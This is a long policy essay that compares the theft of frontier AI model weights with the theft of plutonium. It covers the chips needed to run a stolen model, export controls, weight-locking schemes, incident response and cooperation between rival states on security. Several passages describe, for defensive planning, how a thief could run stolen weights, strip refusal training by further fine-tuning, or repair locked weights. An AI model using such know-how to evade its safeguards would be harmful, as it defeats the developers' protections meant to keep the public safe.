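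The Harvard political scientist Allison (2009), in *A Response to the Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, answers that risk is likelihood multiplied by consequences, so even a small chance of catastrophe can justify a large effort. But the size of that chance still matters a great deal, and expert estimates of the yearly probability of an attack range from one in three billion to more than one in two. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, a yearly chance of one in 1,000 means an average of 100 deaths a year, while one in three billion means practically none. So far, events have favoured the sceptics. In 2004 Allison judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade more likely than not, but none occurred.

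The dispute over how serious the threat of nuclear terrorism is matters less to the people who guard the material. In *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat* (Jenkins and Lauder, 2016), Jenkins thinks the danger is overblown, while Lauder thinks it is growing. But Jenkins also expects that securing weapons and material against seizure, and keeping more states from getting the bomb, would largely take care of the terrorist threat.

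Lackner and Kara, like the National Academies, call access to fissile material the main obstacle, although neither source considers the later stages easy. Governments cannot withdraw published weapon designs, but they can guard the material, which a non-state group cannot make for itself.

The later stages also give the authorities time to search. The IAEA aims to detect a loss within a month, based on how long it thinks a state would need to turn the material into weapon components. A small group would probably need longer. According to the Cato chapter, pursuit would begin immediately after an armed theft. But a quiet theft by an insider may not prompt a search, and nobody was looking for the uranium that Smirnov took from Luch.

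Even with time to search, governments may not recover stolen material. The American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* cites 730 thefts or attempted thefts recorded in the IAEA's incident database between 1993 and 2025. About 400 occurred during transport, and in more than 59 percent of those, or about 240 cases, the material is still missing. The database covers all radioactive material, and most of what goes missing is industrial or medical equipment that could not fuel a nuclear explosion, so the figures are weak evidence of how hard governments would search for a bomb's worth of plutonium.

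### Running a stolen model on one server

The amount of chip memory a thief needs depends mainly on the size of the weights, which is 1 terabyte for a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter. NVIDIA sells a server, the DGX B300, whose eight AI chips have 2.1 terabytes of memory in total. That holds the whole model and leaves more than half the memory for the intermediate results it keeps for each conversation. The server draws about 14 kilowatts, roughly the average use of a dozen American homes, so its electricity use would not reveal it.

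The number of chips needed has fallen quickly. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a guide from the makers of a free program for running language models, covers a model of exactly this size and lists sixteen of NVIDIA's older H800 chips as the minimum for long texts. A successor, Kimi K2.6, stores its weights at about 4 bits each and runs on four of NVIDIA's newer B300 chips (vLLM, *Kimi K2.6*). The much larger Kimi K3 needs only eight B300s or eight comparable chips from AMD (vLLM, *Kimi K3 Is Here*, 2026).

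Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo mentions an estimate that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years, the equivalent of thousands of chips working for a year. Someone with eight such chips would need centuries to repeat the training, but could use a stolen model as soon as it was loaded.

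The thief also needs software that fits the model's design. This is almost no obstacle for a published model, since vLLM can start Kimi K3 with a single command, but an unpublished model could take real work. *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), by LMSYS, which develops a program similar to vLLM, reports that Kimi K3's unusual design broke most of the assumptions built into such software. LMSYS had help from Moonshot AI and NVIDIA, which a thief would not have. Banerjee's short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* says the weights reveal the model's architecture, so a few skilled engineers could probably write the missing software eventually. A thief who also copied the developer's own serving code, a far smaller file than the weights, would not need to write it.

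### From one server to thousands of chips

One server gives a thief the model's full ability but not much output. Suppose, as before, that a server produces 10,000 tokens a second. If an AI agent working on a task uses 50 tokens a second, one server can run 200 agents at once. Larger fleets need proportionally more hardware:

| Servers | Chips | Agents at once | Power for the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
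| 1 | 8 | 200 | 14 kilowatts |
| 500 | 4,000 | 100,000 | 7 megawatts |
| 5,000 | 40,000 | 1 million | 70 megawatts |

A public service is similarly demanding. Providing ten million users with 20,000 tokens each per day would keep about 230 servers, or about 1,850 chips, fully busy. The operator would need more to handle peaks in demand.

Large operators also get more output from each chip. Kimi K2, for example, uses only about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, and the selection varies by token. Chips run such a model efficiently only when they process many requests together. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) therefore describes spreading the model over 128 chips, and the guide to running Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 recommends more than one server for production traffic. Banerjee concludes that even a state such as Russia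 could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it could not match OpenAI's prices.

How much this protects anyone depends on what the thief wants. A criminal gang in one room could run two hundred agents that search a hospital's software for flaws around the clock, which would be a serious threat. A terrorist who wants technical advice may need only one good answer, but would still face physical obstacles that the model cannot remove. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a research update from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that getting the material is the main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb, and a bigger one than getting hazardous knowledge. A government with data centres could do far more with the same file, such as running a hundred thousand agents on its own research.

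### What remains of the owner's safeguards

Most of a developer's safeguards, such as filtering prompts and closing accounts, are not in the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that these safeguards stop working once a model is published and other people run their own copies. They don't work on a stolen copy either.

Stolen weights still include the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but this training offers little protection. According to *AI Security Priorities*, researchers have removed such safeguards by training models further on relatively few examples, without reducing the models' abilities. By contrast, a prompt that tricks a model may work only once, and the developer can often block it afterwards.

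A thief will find it harder to add dangerous information that the model never learned. If a developer leaves some of that information out of the training data, the weights do not contain it and the thief has to find it elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum considers this approach promising but calls its effectiveness an open research question. The approach would also do little against misuse of general skills such as programming, which customers pay for.

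### Locking weights to approved hardware

Some nuclear weapons have coded locks, called permissive action links, that prevent anyone without the code from setting them off. The National Academies think such controls would probably stop thieves from using a stolen American weapon, though little is publicly known about how well other countries' controls work. Thieves who could not defeat the lock might still be able to take out the fissile material and use it in their own device.

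An ordinary weight file has no such lock. Confidential computing protects the weights inside an approved machine, but *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) notes that it does not prevent misuse once a usable copy has left that machine. The paper proposes changing selected weights so that the model no longer works. The positions and correct values of those weights serve as the key, which the developer keeps in secure hardware. *LLA* (2025) describes a related design, in which the model works properly only with a secret key supplied by a small circuit in the AI chip. The developer could then publish every parameter without giving away a working model.

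Both designs leave most of the model intact, so a thief who cannot obtain the key might train the model further until the damaged parts work again, much as thieves might salvage the fissile material from a warhead they cannot detonate. *LLA* includes tests against several attacks, but a state that steals a frontier model could put far more chips and engineers into the repair than a research team can.

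Encrypting the whole file leaves a thief nothing usable, but only if no readable copy exists anywhere. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore proposes chips that encrypt the weights during training, so that nobody could run the finished model without a key. Chip manufacturers would have to build new security processors to control what enters and leaves each chip. Even then, the paper describes locking as a way to delay or control a model's use, not as a complete safeguard.

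*AI Security Priorities* describes a stronger version called a "secure weight module", a sealed device that would store the weights, perform all the calculations and output only answers. It would have no operating system for an intruder to take over. But existing tamper-proof devices contain fairly simple circuits, whereas this one would have to hold a powerful AI chip. The paper cites estimates of 18 months to four years for developing tamper resistance against the most capable states, and forecasts that the complete module is several years from production.

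*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of what existing hardware can do. One system it cites prevents protected regions from being copied and can move a region to another machine in 0.7 seconds. However, that time is for regions holding up to 16 kilobytes, about a sixty-millionth of a one-terabyte weight file.

The most radical option is to build the weights into the chip. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that the company Taalas makes chips that each run a single model, at about 17,000 tokens a second per user, roughly ten times as fast as a general-purpose AI chip. Guards could count these chips and search for missing ones, as they do with containers of plutonium. But the factory would need the weights to make the chips, so a thief could still try to steal them there. The developer would also have to replace the hardware whenever it changed the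 model.

### Chip export controls after a theft

Export controls on AI chips are unlikely to keep a small group from running a stolen model. A group that needs four to sixteen chips can buy them from smugglers or rent them in a country where they are legal. Renting is riskier because the cloud provider might recognise the model. Confidential computing would lower that risk because it shields a customer's server from the provider, even when the customer is a thief.

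The controls limit how many copies of a stolen model a government can run, but China already has enough chips to run many. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 NVIDIA H800 chips. In groups of sixteen, those chips could run 128 copies of a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, and DeepSeek is only one Chinese company. Another, Moonshot AI, released the larger Kimi K3 in July 2026, and training a model of that size takes far more computing power than running a copy of it.

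Chips are still scarce enough in China to limit how widely a stolen model could be run. The Business Times, reporting that Z.AI had missed its release date, described American chip curbs and the crackdown on distillation as threats to Chinese model development. A government short of chips would have to take some from its own developers to offer a stolen model to millions of people. The shortage would matter much less to an intelligence agency that needed only a few hundred AI agents. Export controls therefore reduce the economic value of a theft more than its value for espionage or cyberattacks.

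### Planning a response

After stolen plutonium has left the building, the thieves must still turn it into a weapon, and that is the best time to respond. The best time to respond to a theft of model weights is earlier, before the copy is complete. A limit on outbound data can give staff weeks or months to notice the transfer and stop it. Once the copy is complete, a thief with a server and software ready could use the model the same day.

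Developers have few tested plans for responding to model theft. *AI Security Priorities* finds that existing procedures for security incidents largely don't cover it, and that there is no clear way to detect it, trace it or repair the damage. The measures the paper suggests for AI providers include isolating servers, revoking access and returning to an earlier version of a model. These can stop an intruder who is still inside the developer's systems, but they have no effect on a copy that has already been stolen. The paper also recommends exercises that simulate a theft.

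After a theft, the most useful thing a developer can do is warn the people the model could harm. If the model is good at finding software flaws, for example, the developer can use its own copy to look for them first and tell the affected companies, so they can fix their systems before an attack. Other AI companies need to know how the thief got in, and cloud providers can watch for the stolen model. A developer may hesitate to admit a theft for fear of lawsuits and lost business. *AI Security Priorities* suggests legal protection for companies that report incidents in good faith.

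Searching for the thief is still worthwhile. Police who act within hours may seize the only copy, although they could not be sure there were no others, and an arrest may prevent the next theft. A fleet of a million agents would also need a 70-megawatt site, which is hard to hide from a government that is looking for it, unless another government is protecting it. But a response plan cannot depend on getting the weights back. It should specify who may cut a data centre's outbound connection on suspicion alone, because a thief may finish copying while staff wait for proof.

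## How long stolen material and stolen weights keep their value

A thief can hide plutonium for decades before using or selling it, because it hardly changes in that time. A stolen weight file does not change at all, but other developers keep releasing better models, so any lead it gives over competitors usually disappears within a year. If the model can help someone carry out an attack that kills many people, that danger lasts much longer.

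### Plutonium after decades in storage

Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons-grade plutonium, has a half-life of about 24,100 years. The share left after t years is:

share left = 2^(−t ÷ 24,100)

About 0.14 percent of plutonium-239 decays in 50 years. A thief who hid 8 kg would lose 11.5 grams in that time, and it would take about 350 years to lose 1 percent. Highly enriched uranium loses practically nothing, because uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years.

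Plutonium does change in other ways. When an atom of plutonium-239 decays, it turns into uranium and releases a helium nucleus, which damages the surrounding metal. Americium also builds up and makes old plutonium harder to handle. These changes matter most to the owner of a modern warhead, because its plutonium core, called a pit, must perform within narrow limits. JASON (2026), a panel of scientists that advises the American government, defines the end of a pit's lifetime as the point at which ageing has reduced the weapon's performance margin by an unacceptable amount.

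American studies put that point far in the future. In 2006 JASON concluded that most types of pit would last at least 100 years, according to NNSA, the agency that maintains the warheads. Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores* cites a 2012 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study that found no unexpected ageing problems for at least 150 years. The Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* reports that a newer JASON study also found slow ageing. But *Nuclear Weapons*, a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, notes that most American pits are at least 30 years old and that decay can affect their performance. *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study*, from Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group critical of new pit production, reports that JASON still recommends the capacity to make new pits in case ageing becomes a problem.

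These doubts concern whether an old pit still suits a particular warhead. A thief who wanted to build a crude device could melt and recast the metal, and a chemist could remove the americium. Material stolen decades ago is therefore still dangerous, and an owner has to guard its stock indefinitely unless it changes the material. The owner can dilute highly enriched uranium with natural uranium, for example, or, as Britain plans to do, convert plutonium into a form for burial.

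### How soon a free equivalent appears

A stolen model stops giving a thief a competitive advantage once the thief could have obtained an equally good one without stealing it. That happens at the latest when someone publishes an open-weight model that matches it. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is therefore a rough guide to how long a stolen model stays valuable to a competitor.

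*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured in days how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model scored about as well as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Someone who stole Fable 5.1 on its release day would have had about two months before a model with a similar score was free to download. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days.

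Other researchers have measured the lag in different ways. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined many benchmarks (standard tests) into one index. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro partly on unpublished tests. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete. Two studies cover only the skills needed for cyberattacks: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

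| Source | Date of estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
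| AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | About 3 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind, while CAISI found eight. Open-weight developers may train their models more heavily for public benchmarks, which would make the lag look too short. Private benchmarks can make it look too long, because testers often keep their questions secret by running open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and *How far behind are open models* warns that faulty hosting may lower the scores. Four to eight months is a reasonable estimate for most abilities, with the longer figures more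 likely for work unlike any public test.

Whether the lag is still shrinking is unclear. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, so it has probably fallen since then. But *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. For cyberattack skills, however, AISI found that the lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and fell in 2026. Distillation may be keeping the lag short, since the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. If developers stopped distillation, stolen weights might keep their value longer.

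All these figures give the age of abilities that open-weight models have just matched, but a thief would want to know how long today's best model will stay ahead. Some advantages last longer than the average suggests. Raschka puts Kimi K3 only 95 days behind in general ability when its weights were released in July 2026. That month, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 of these flaws into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

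The figures also count from a model's public release. If a thief takes a model three months before its release and open-weight developers match it four months after its release, the thief will have had the model for seven months by then.

### Falling costs

A stolen model may become too expensive to be worth running before a better one is freely available. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of cyber tasks that both models solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The difference was smaller in another pair, where Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2, released by Z.AI four months later, cost $6.12.

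These are advertised prices, which include the seller's profit, while a thief pays only for chips and electricity. The comparison is also between flagship models and cheaper ones. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, DeepSeek cost between 53 percent less and 41 percent more, depending on the test.

The training cost that a thief avoids also shrinks over time. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months, as the estimate cited by RAND suggests, repeating a $1 billion training run would cost $500 million after eight months and $125 million after two years. Cheaper chips would lower the cost further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

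### A thief nine months behind

Suppose a rival developer would need nine months to build a model as good as the one it steals. It copies the weights quickly and needs one month to put them to use:

months of advantage = lag − copying time − set-up time

The rival gains 9 − 1 = 8 months. After that, its own model matches the stolen one, and the theft gives it no further advantage. Nine months is a plausible lag for a Chinese developer, although it may now be too long. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that, before Kimi K3 appeared, American AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates of a six- to 12-month lag. If the lag were three months, the same theft would gain the rival only two months.

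A limit on outbound data reduces this advantage even if nobody notices the theft. At 10 gigabytes a day, a weights file the size of Kimi K3's takes 156 days to copy, or just over five months. The rival would then have less than three months of advantage left. If it had been only four months behind, the model would be out of date before the copy was complete. Stealing plutonium slowly doesn't reduce its value, but more trips mean more chances of getting caught.

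The advantage can outlast those eight months if the stolen model speeds up the rival's own research. After the month of set-up, the rival still has eight months of work to do. If the model makes its researchers 25 percent faster, they finish that work in 6.4 months and reach the stolen model's level after 7.4 months instead of nine. The rival then stays 1.6 months ahead of where it would have been:

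lasting gain = (lag − set-up time) × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

| Speed of research with the stolen model | Time to reach its level | Lasting gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9 months | None |
| 1.25 times as fast | 7.4 months | 1.6 months |
| Twice as fast | 5 months | 4 months |
| Four times as fast | 3 months | 6 months |

How much stolen weights speed up a rival's research depends on the models the rival could already use. If a free model helps its researchers almost as much, the theft adds little.

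### Abilities that stay dangerous

Stolen weights lose competitive value as other people get better models, but they remain just as capable of helping someone cause a mass-casualty attack. If a model can guide a terrorist through making a dangerous pathogen, that guidance is just as useful after a better model appears.

Kimi K3's results on cyberattacks illustrate the difference. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. But it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and UK AISI / CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The existence of better models does nothing to protect such a company. (The simulation had no active defenders, so a well-guarded network would be harder to attack.)

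Better defences reduce the danger. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical software flaws disclosed in October 2026 and a growing effort to fix them. Once a company installs a fix, no model can use that flaw against it. But a published fix can help attackers before users install it. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Defences against a new pathogen, such as vaccines and better ventilation, usually take much longer to reach everyone than a software update.

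A theft also matters less once someone publishes an equally dangerous model, but publication does not make the world safer, and Özcan and colleagues stress that nobody can recall published weights. Protecting closed models for a long time will do little good if open-weight developers match every dangerous ability within months. It will do more good if governments or developers keep models with those abilities closed. This problem does not arise with plutonium, which no one gives away.

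Even a few months of protection help if defenders use them well. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, much like Toner's adaptation buffers.

### Whether months could decide a race

The developer of an ordinary commercial product can fairly argue for tolerating some theft, because weights lose their competitive value so quickly. Strict security slows researchers down, and the developer might do better to put the effort into its next model. A rival that steals a customer-service model can compete more cheaply for a few months, and the developer can replace the model.

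The argument is much weaker if AI systems do much of AI research. The Cipher Brief warns that unreleased models built to automate research or produce training data could help Chinese developers create the next generation of models and reach long-term parity with the United States. In that case, a lead of months could grow quickly.

Suppose the leader starts nine months ahead of a rival, and its best model lets it do four months' worth of ordinary research every month. Over the next nine months, the leader does 36 months' worth of research and the rival, without such a model, does nine, so the gap widens from nine months' worth to 36. If the rival steals the model at the start and needs one month to set it up, it does one month's worth of research in that month and 32 months' worth in the remaining eight, so the gap grows only to 12.

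This example depends heavily on the assumed speed-up, which The Cipher Brief does not estimate. Research also needs chips for experiments, so a rival with fewer chips could not make the same use of the model. The leader would also keep improving its own model, while the stolen copy would stay the same unless the rival trained it further. Still, a developer cannot assume a theft would be tolerable just because the model will be out of date in a year. It first has to know how much the model speeds up research, which it may learn only after using the model for some time.

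### How long to guard a model

Competitive secrets need strict protection for a short time. Protection matters most from the final stages of training until competitors have a model as good, including the months before release, when outsiders can't even distil the model. After that, the developer can relax controls that slow its staff, provided the model has no dangerous abilities and its files reveal no training methods that competitors still lack. But by then the developer will usually have a newer model to protect, so the strict controls stay in place while the models they protect change. A plutonium store, by contrast, may hold the same material for decades.

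Weights with dangerous abilities need protection for as long as they exist and could still add to the harm someone can do, so a developer must keep protecting such a model even after customers stop using it and it is retired. The developer can encrypt the weights and guard the key, or destroy every copy. Anthropic has promised to preserve its released models, which rules out destroying them, so if one had a dangerous ability, the company might have to guard it for many years.

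The short life of competitive value also helps the defender, because a thief who wants to keep up has to steal again. Suppose a rival needs a new model every three months and each theft has a 20 percent chance of detection. The chance of catching at least one of n thefts is:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.8^n

The chance that at least one theft has been detected is 59 percent after one year and four thefts, and 83 percent after two years and eight thefts. Detection would not recover the models already stolen, but it could stop further thefts.

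The calculation assumes that each theft carries its own risk. But an intruder with a hidden route into a developer's systems may be able to use it to steal every new model with little added risk. Even Smirnov, who had to make at least a dozen trips to carry his uranium out of Luch, was not caught on any of them. Developers therefore need to look for intruders again with each new model, and take steps such as replacing passwords and keys and rebuilding the servers before the weights arrive. A terrorist group that wants one dangerous ability needs only one theft, so the developer may have only one chance to stop it.

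## State thieves and the incentive to help a rival's security

A rival government is the thief most likely to come back for each new model, and it has far more money and skill than a criminal gang. A nuclear-style security agreement would need that same government's cooperation. Nuclear powers seldom face this conflict of interest, because they generally have no plans to steal the plutonium they help a rival guard.

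### The attacker a nuclear site must defeat

Nuclear operators plan their defences around a design basis threat, the official description of the attacker a site must be able to defeat. Intelligence and police agencies assess who might try to steal material or sabotage a site, and a regulator then decides which of those attackers the operator must handle. The regulator specifies the attackers' number, weapons, vehicles, computer skills and knowledge of the site, and whether an insider would help them. The operator designs its barriers, alarms and guard force to match. Governments keep the details secret because attackers could use them to work out how large a force they would need.

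The attackers in these descriptions are terrorists, criminals and insiders. Protecting a site from a foreign government is the state's job, since a power company can hire guards but isn't expected to run an air defence. Since 1967, American rules have not required reactor owners to design plants to withstand an attack by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. The rule followed an objection to a planned reactor in Florida, within easy reach of Cuba.

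Governments have occasionally been suspected of stealing fissile material. In the 1960s a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for around 90 kg of highly enriched uranium, and some American officials suspected that Israel had taken it for a weapons programme. Investigators never settled the question. A state still trying to build its first bomb may have a strong motive to steal fissile material, but the United States, Russia and China have none, because each already has plenty.

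### The attackers AI developers plan for

AI developers decide for themselves which attackers to plan for. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is aimed mainly at non-state attackers. It covers state-sponsored hackers only if they use broad techniques not aimed at a particular target, and it excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a foreign state. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical LessWrong post, quotes these details from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its rules for managing dangerous capabilities.

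Anthropic repeated the exclusion in its August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on that document, explains that sophisticated insiders and states with "novel zero-day chains" are out of scope. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to its maker, and a chain uses several flaws in sequence to get deeper into a system. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could currently stop such attackers.

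A reactor owner and an AI developer both leave defence against the strongest attackers to others, and the reactor owner has better reason to. A foreign army would have to get past the American armed forces to reach a power station, but a foreign intelligence service can attack a company's network directly from abroad, usually with no government defences in the way.

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that security reviews had put both companies at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. That is enough to stop many criminals, but only RAND's top two levels are meant to withstand state operations. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has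 studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

Anthropic disputed this account of the reviews and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, because outside reviewers can miss a company's best controls, although they can equally miss its worst weaknesses. But it does little to show that Anthropic is secure against state attackers, since the company concedes in its own August report that it cannot stop the most capable ones. Whether Anthropic fully meets SL3 remains in dispute.

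Anthropic could also meet its own ASL-3 standard and still fall short of RAND's SL3, because RAND's level covers insiders with real access to the weights and Anthropic's standard excludes the more sophisticated of those insiders. Outsiders cannot easily check the size of this gap, since Anthropic listed ten of its security controls in August but withheld its caveats about six of them.

Rosen thinks better protection would require companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control supply chains more tightly and restrict employees' access, which could slow model development. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Rosen also wants the US government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help. That would bring AI closer to the nuclear arrangement, in which the state at least tells operators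 what threats to prepare for. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, would go further and require the companies to do more.

### What a rival's spies could gain

A state thief has the chips and engineers to use a frontier model at scale, and could gain months in a race with the owner. The gain is largest for models that customers cannot use, because a rival cannot distil them instead. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, including one it calls Model 2 (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026). The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models at the time (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

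Spies inside a developer's network may also find what its models have discovered. American officials disclosed in early December 2026 that software developed by OpenAI and Anthropic could break certain encryption standards. An intelligence service would value such software highly, even without the weights.

Anthropic expects theft to become more tempting as stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make it harder to learn from its models' answers. It also expects defence to get harder as it adds data centres run by providers with uneven security and as attackers get more capable models.

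### When helping a rival pays

A government deciding whether to help protect a rival's models can weigh what it would gain against what it would give up. It should help if:

R × H > S + K

R is the reduction in the chance that a third party, such as a gang or a terrorist group, steals the rival's model. H is the harm that such a theft would do to the helping country. S is the value of the spying that better security would prevent, and K is the value of the secrets the helper would reveal.

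R includes only thefts that the help prevents. The rival already has reasons to keep criminals out and would fix some weaknesses without help. H includes only the harm that thieves could not do by other means, so it is close to zero if they could download an equally capable open-weight model.

For plutonium, S is almost zero between nuclear powers. For weights, it may be larger than everything else in the inequality. The table uses invented figures to illustrate this, with money in billions of dollars a year:

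| What the helper would protect | R (percentage points) | H | R × H | S | K | Net gain from helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's plutonium | 0.4 | 1,000 | 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Rival's frontier model | 10 | 50 | 5 | 8 | 1 | −4 |
| Rival's model with a mass-casualty ability | 10 | 200 | 20 | 8 | 1 | 11 |

In the second row, helping would reduce the chance of third-party theft by 10 percentage points, a benefit of $5 billion. But it would also cut the chance that the helper's own spies steal the rival's model from 50 percent to 10 percent. The model is worth $20 billion to the helper, so the expected loss is 40 percent of that, or $8 billion. Revealed secrets add $1 billion, bringing the total cost to $9 billion. The harm from third-party theft would have to exceed $90 billion for the benefit to outweigh the cost.

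In the third row, the costs are the same but the model is much more dangerous, so helping is clearly worthwhile. Rivals therefore have most reason to cooperate on models that could help a small group kill many people, and least reason on those that mainly bring commercial or military advantage. But one model may do both, and a government may not know what a rival's model can do until the rival has finished testing it.

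Preventing distillation could also make cooperation on weights harder. Suppose the helper could get half the value of the model in the second row by distilling it. Stealing the weights would then add only $10 billion, so the lost spying would cost $4 billion instead of $8 billion. Both sides of the inequality would equal $5 billion. If the rival then stopped the distillation, helping would again cost more than it was worth.

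The two governments would also assign different values to the terms of the inequality. A country with weaker models has more to gain from spying, so its S is high. The leading country gains less by stealing, particularly if its rival publishes many of its best models, but it may have more security technology to reveal. American officials might therefore hesitate because of K and Chinese officials because of S, and an offer designed to reassure one side would do little to reassure the other.

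### How much a helper has to reveal

Permissive action links, the coded locks on some nuclear weapons, illustrate how much K depends on the technology. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose study Hatz reviewed, examined American decisions about nuclear assistance to the Soviet Union (1961–63), China (1990–99), Pakistan (1998–2003) and Russia (1994–2007).

The early locks were fairly simple electromechanical devices, and their value was mostly in the idea. American officials could share that idea in conversation or in public, as John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, did in a speech in December 1962. Soviet engineers could then design their own locks without examining an American one.

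By the 1990s, engineers had built the locks deep into American warheads, so fully explaining a lock could reveal something about the weapon. Chinese specialists were interested in the technology, but the United States did not share it. The two countries' weapons laboratories began formal exchanges only in the mid-1990s, and these soon ended amid American accusations of Chinese nuclear espionage.

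Pakistan received American equipment and training for protecting its weapons, but not the locks. American officials had legal doubts about providing them, and Pakistani officials feared that an American device inside a warhead might contain a hidden "kill switch" that could disable the weapon. A helper's promise cannot remove this fear. The recipient has to trust the helper unless it understands the device well enough to check it, and giving it that understanding requires the helper to reveal a great deal.

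Cooperation with Russia went further. Scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories had visited each other since 1992, and a 1994 agreement allowed them to exchange technical information on warhead safety and security. Ding concludes that cooperation on complex technologies requires trust between technical experts who have already worked together, as well as political willingness. The comparison supports this, but four cases are too few to separate the effect of trust from the effects of other differences. For example, Russia in the 1990s was short of money, and many American officials no longer regarded it as an enemy.

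Some protections for model weights resemble the early locks in that a developer anywhere can read about one, such as a limit on outbound data, and build its own version. RAND has published its security levels and the measures for reaching them, and Anthropic has published many of its controls. K is zero for that knowledge because any rival already has it.

Confidential computing is more like the later locks. It depends on details of the chip, and a developer that uses it has to trust the manufacturer's signature on each report of what software is running. A Chinese developer may be unwilling to trust an American manufacturer's signature. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20 chips it sold there. NVIDIA denied installing any. American companies would presumably be as wary of a Chinese security chip.

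Joint work on making models themselves safer has a similar problem, because sharing a safety method with a rival may also improve the rival's products. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models safer but also much more useful. Tests of whether a model can help build biological or nuclear weapons are hard to develop jointly for a different reason, which is that a useful test may contain information that governments keep secret.

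### Keeping out criminals but not spies

Governments could avoid much of the conflict by helping each other only with basic security. A developer that moved from SL2 to SL3 would stop many criminal gangs, but a capable intelligence service could still get in. Continuing with the invented figures, suppose basic help reduced the chance of third-party theft by 8 percentage points and the chance of successful spying by only 5. Helping would avoid $4 billion of expected harm and cost $1 billion in lost spying and perhaps $0.5 billion in revealed secrets, a net gain of about $2.5 billion.

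This is probably the most realistic basis for cooperation between rivals, though an odd one. Each government would help protect the other against every thief but itself. The governments could not state this in a public agreement, but neither would have to give up spying to sign one.

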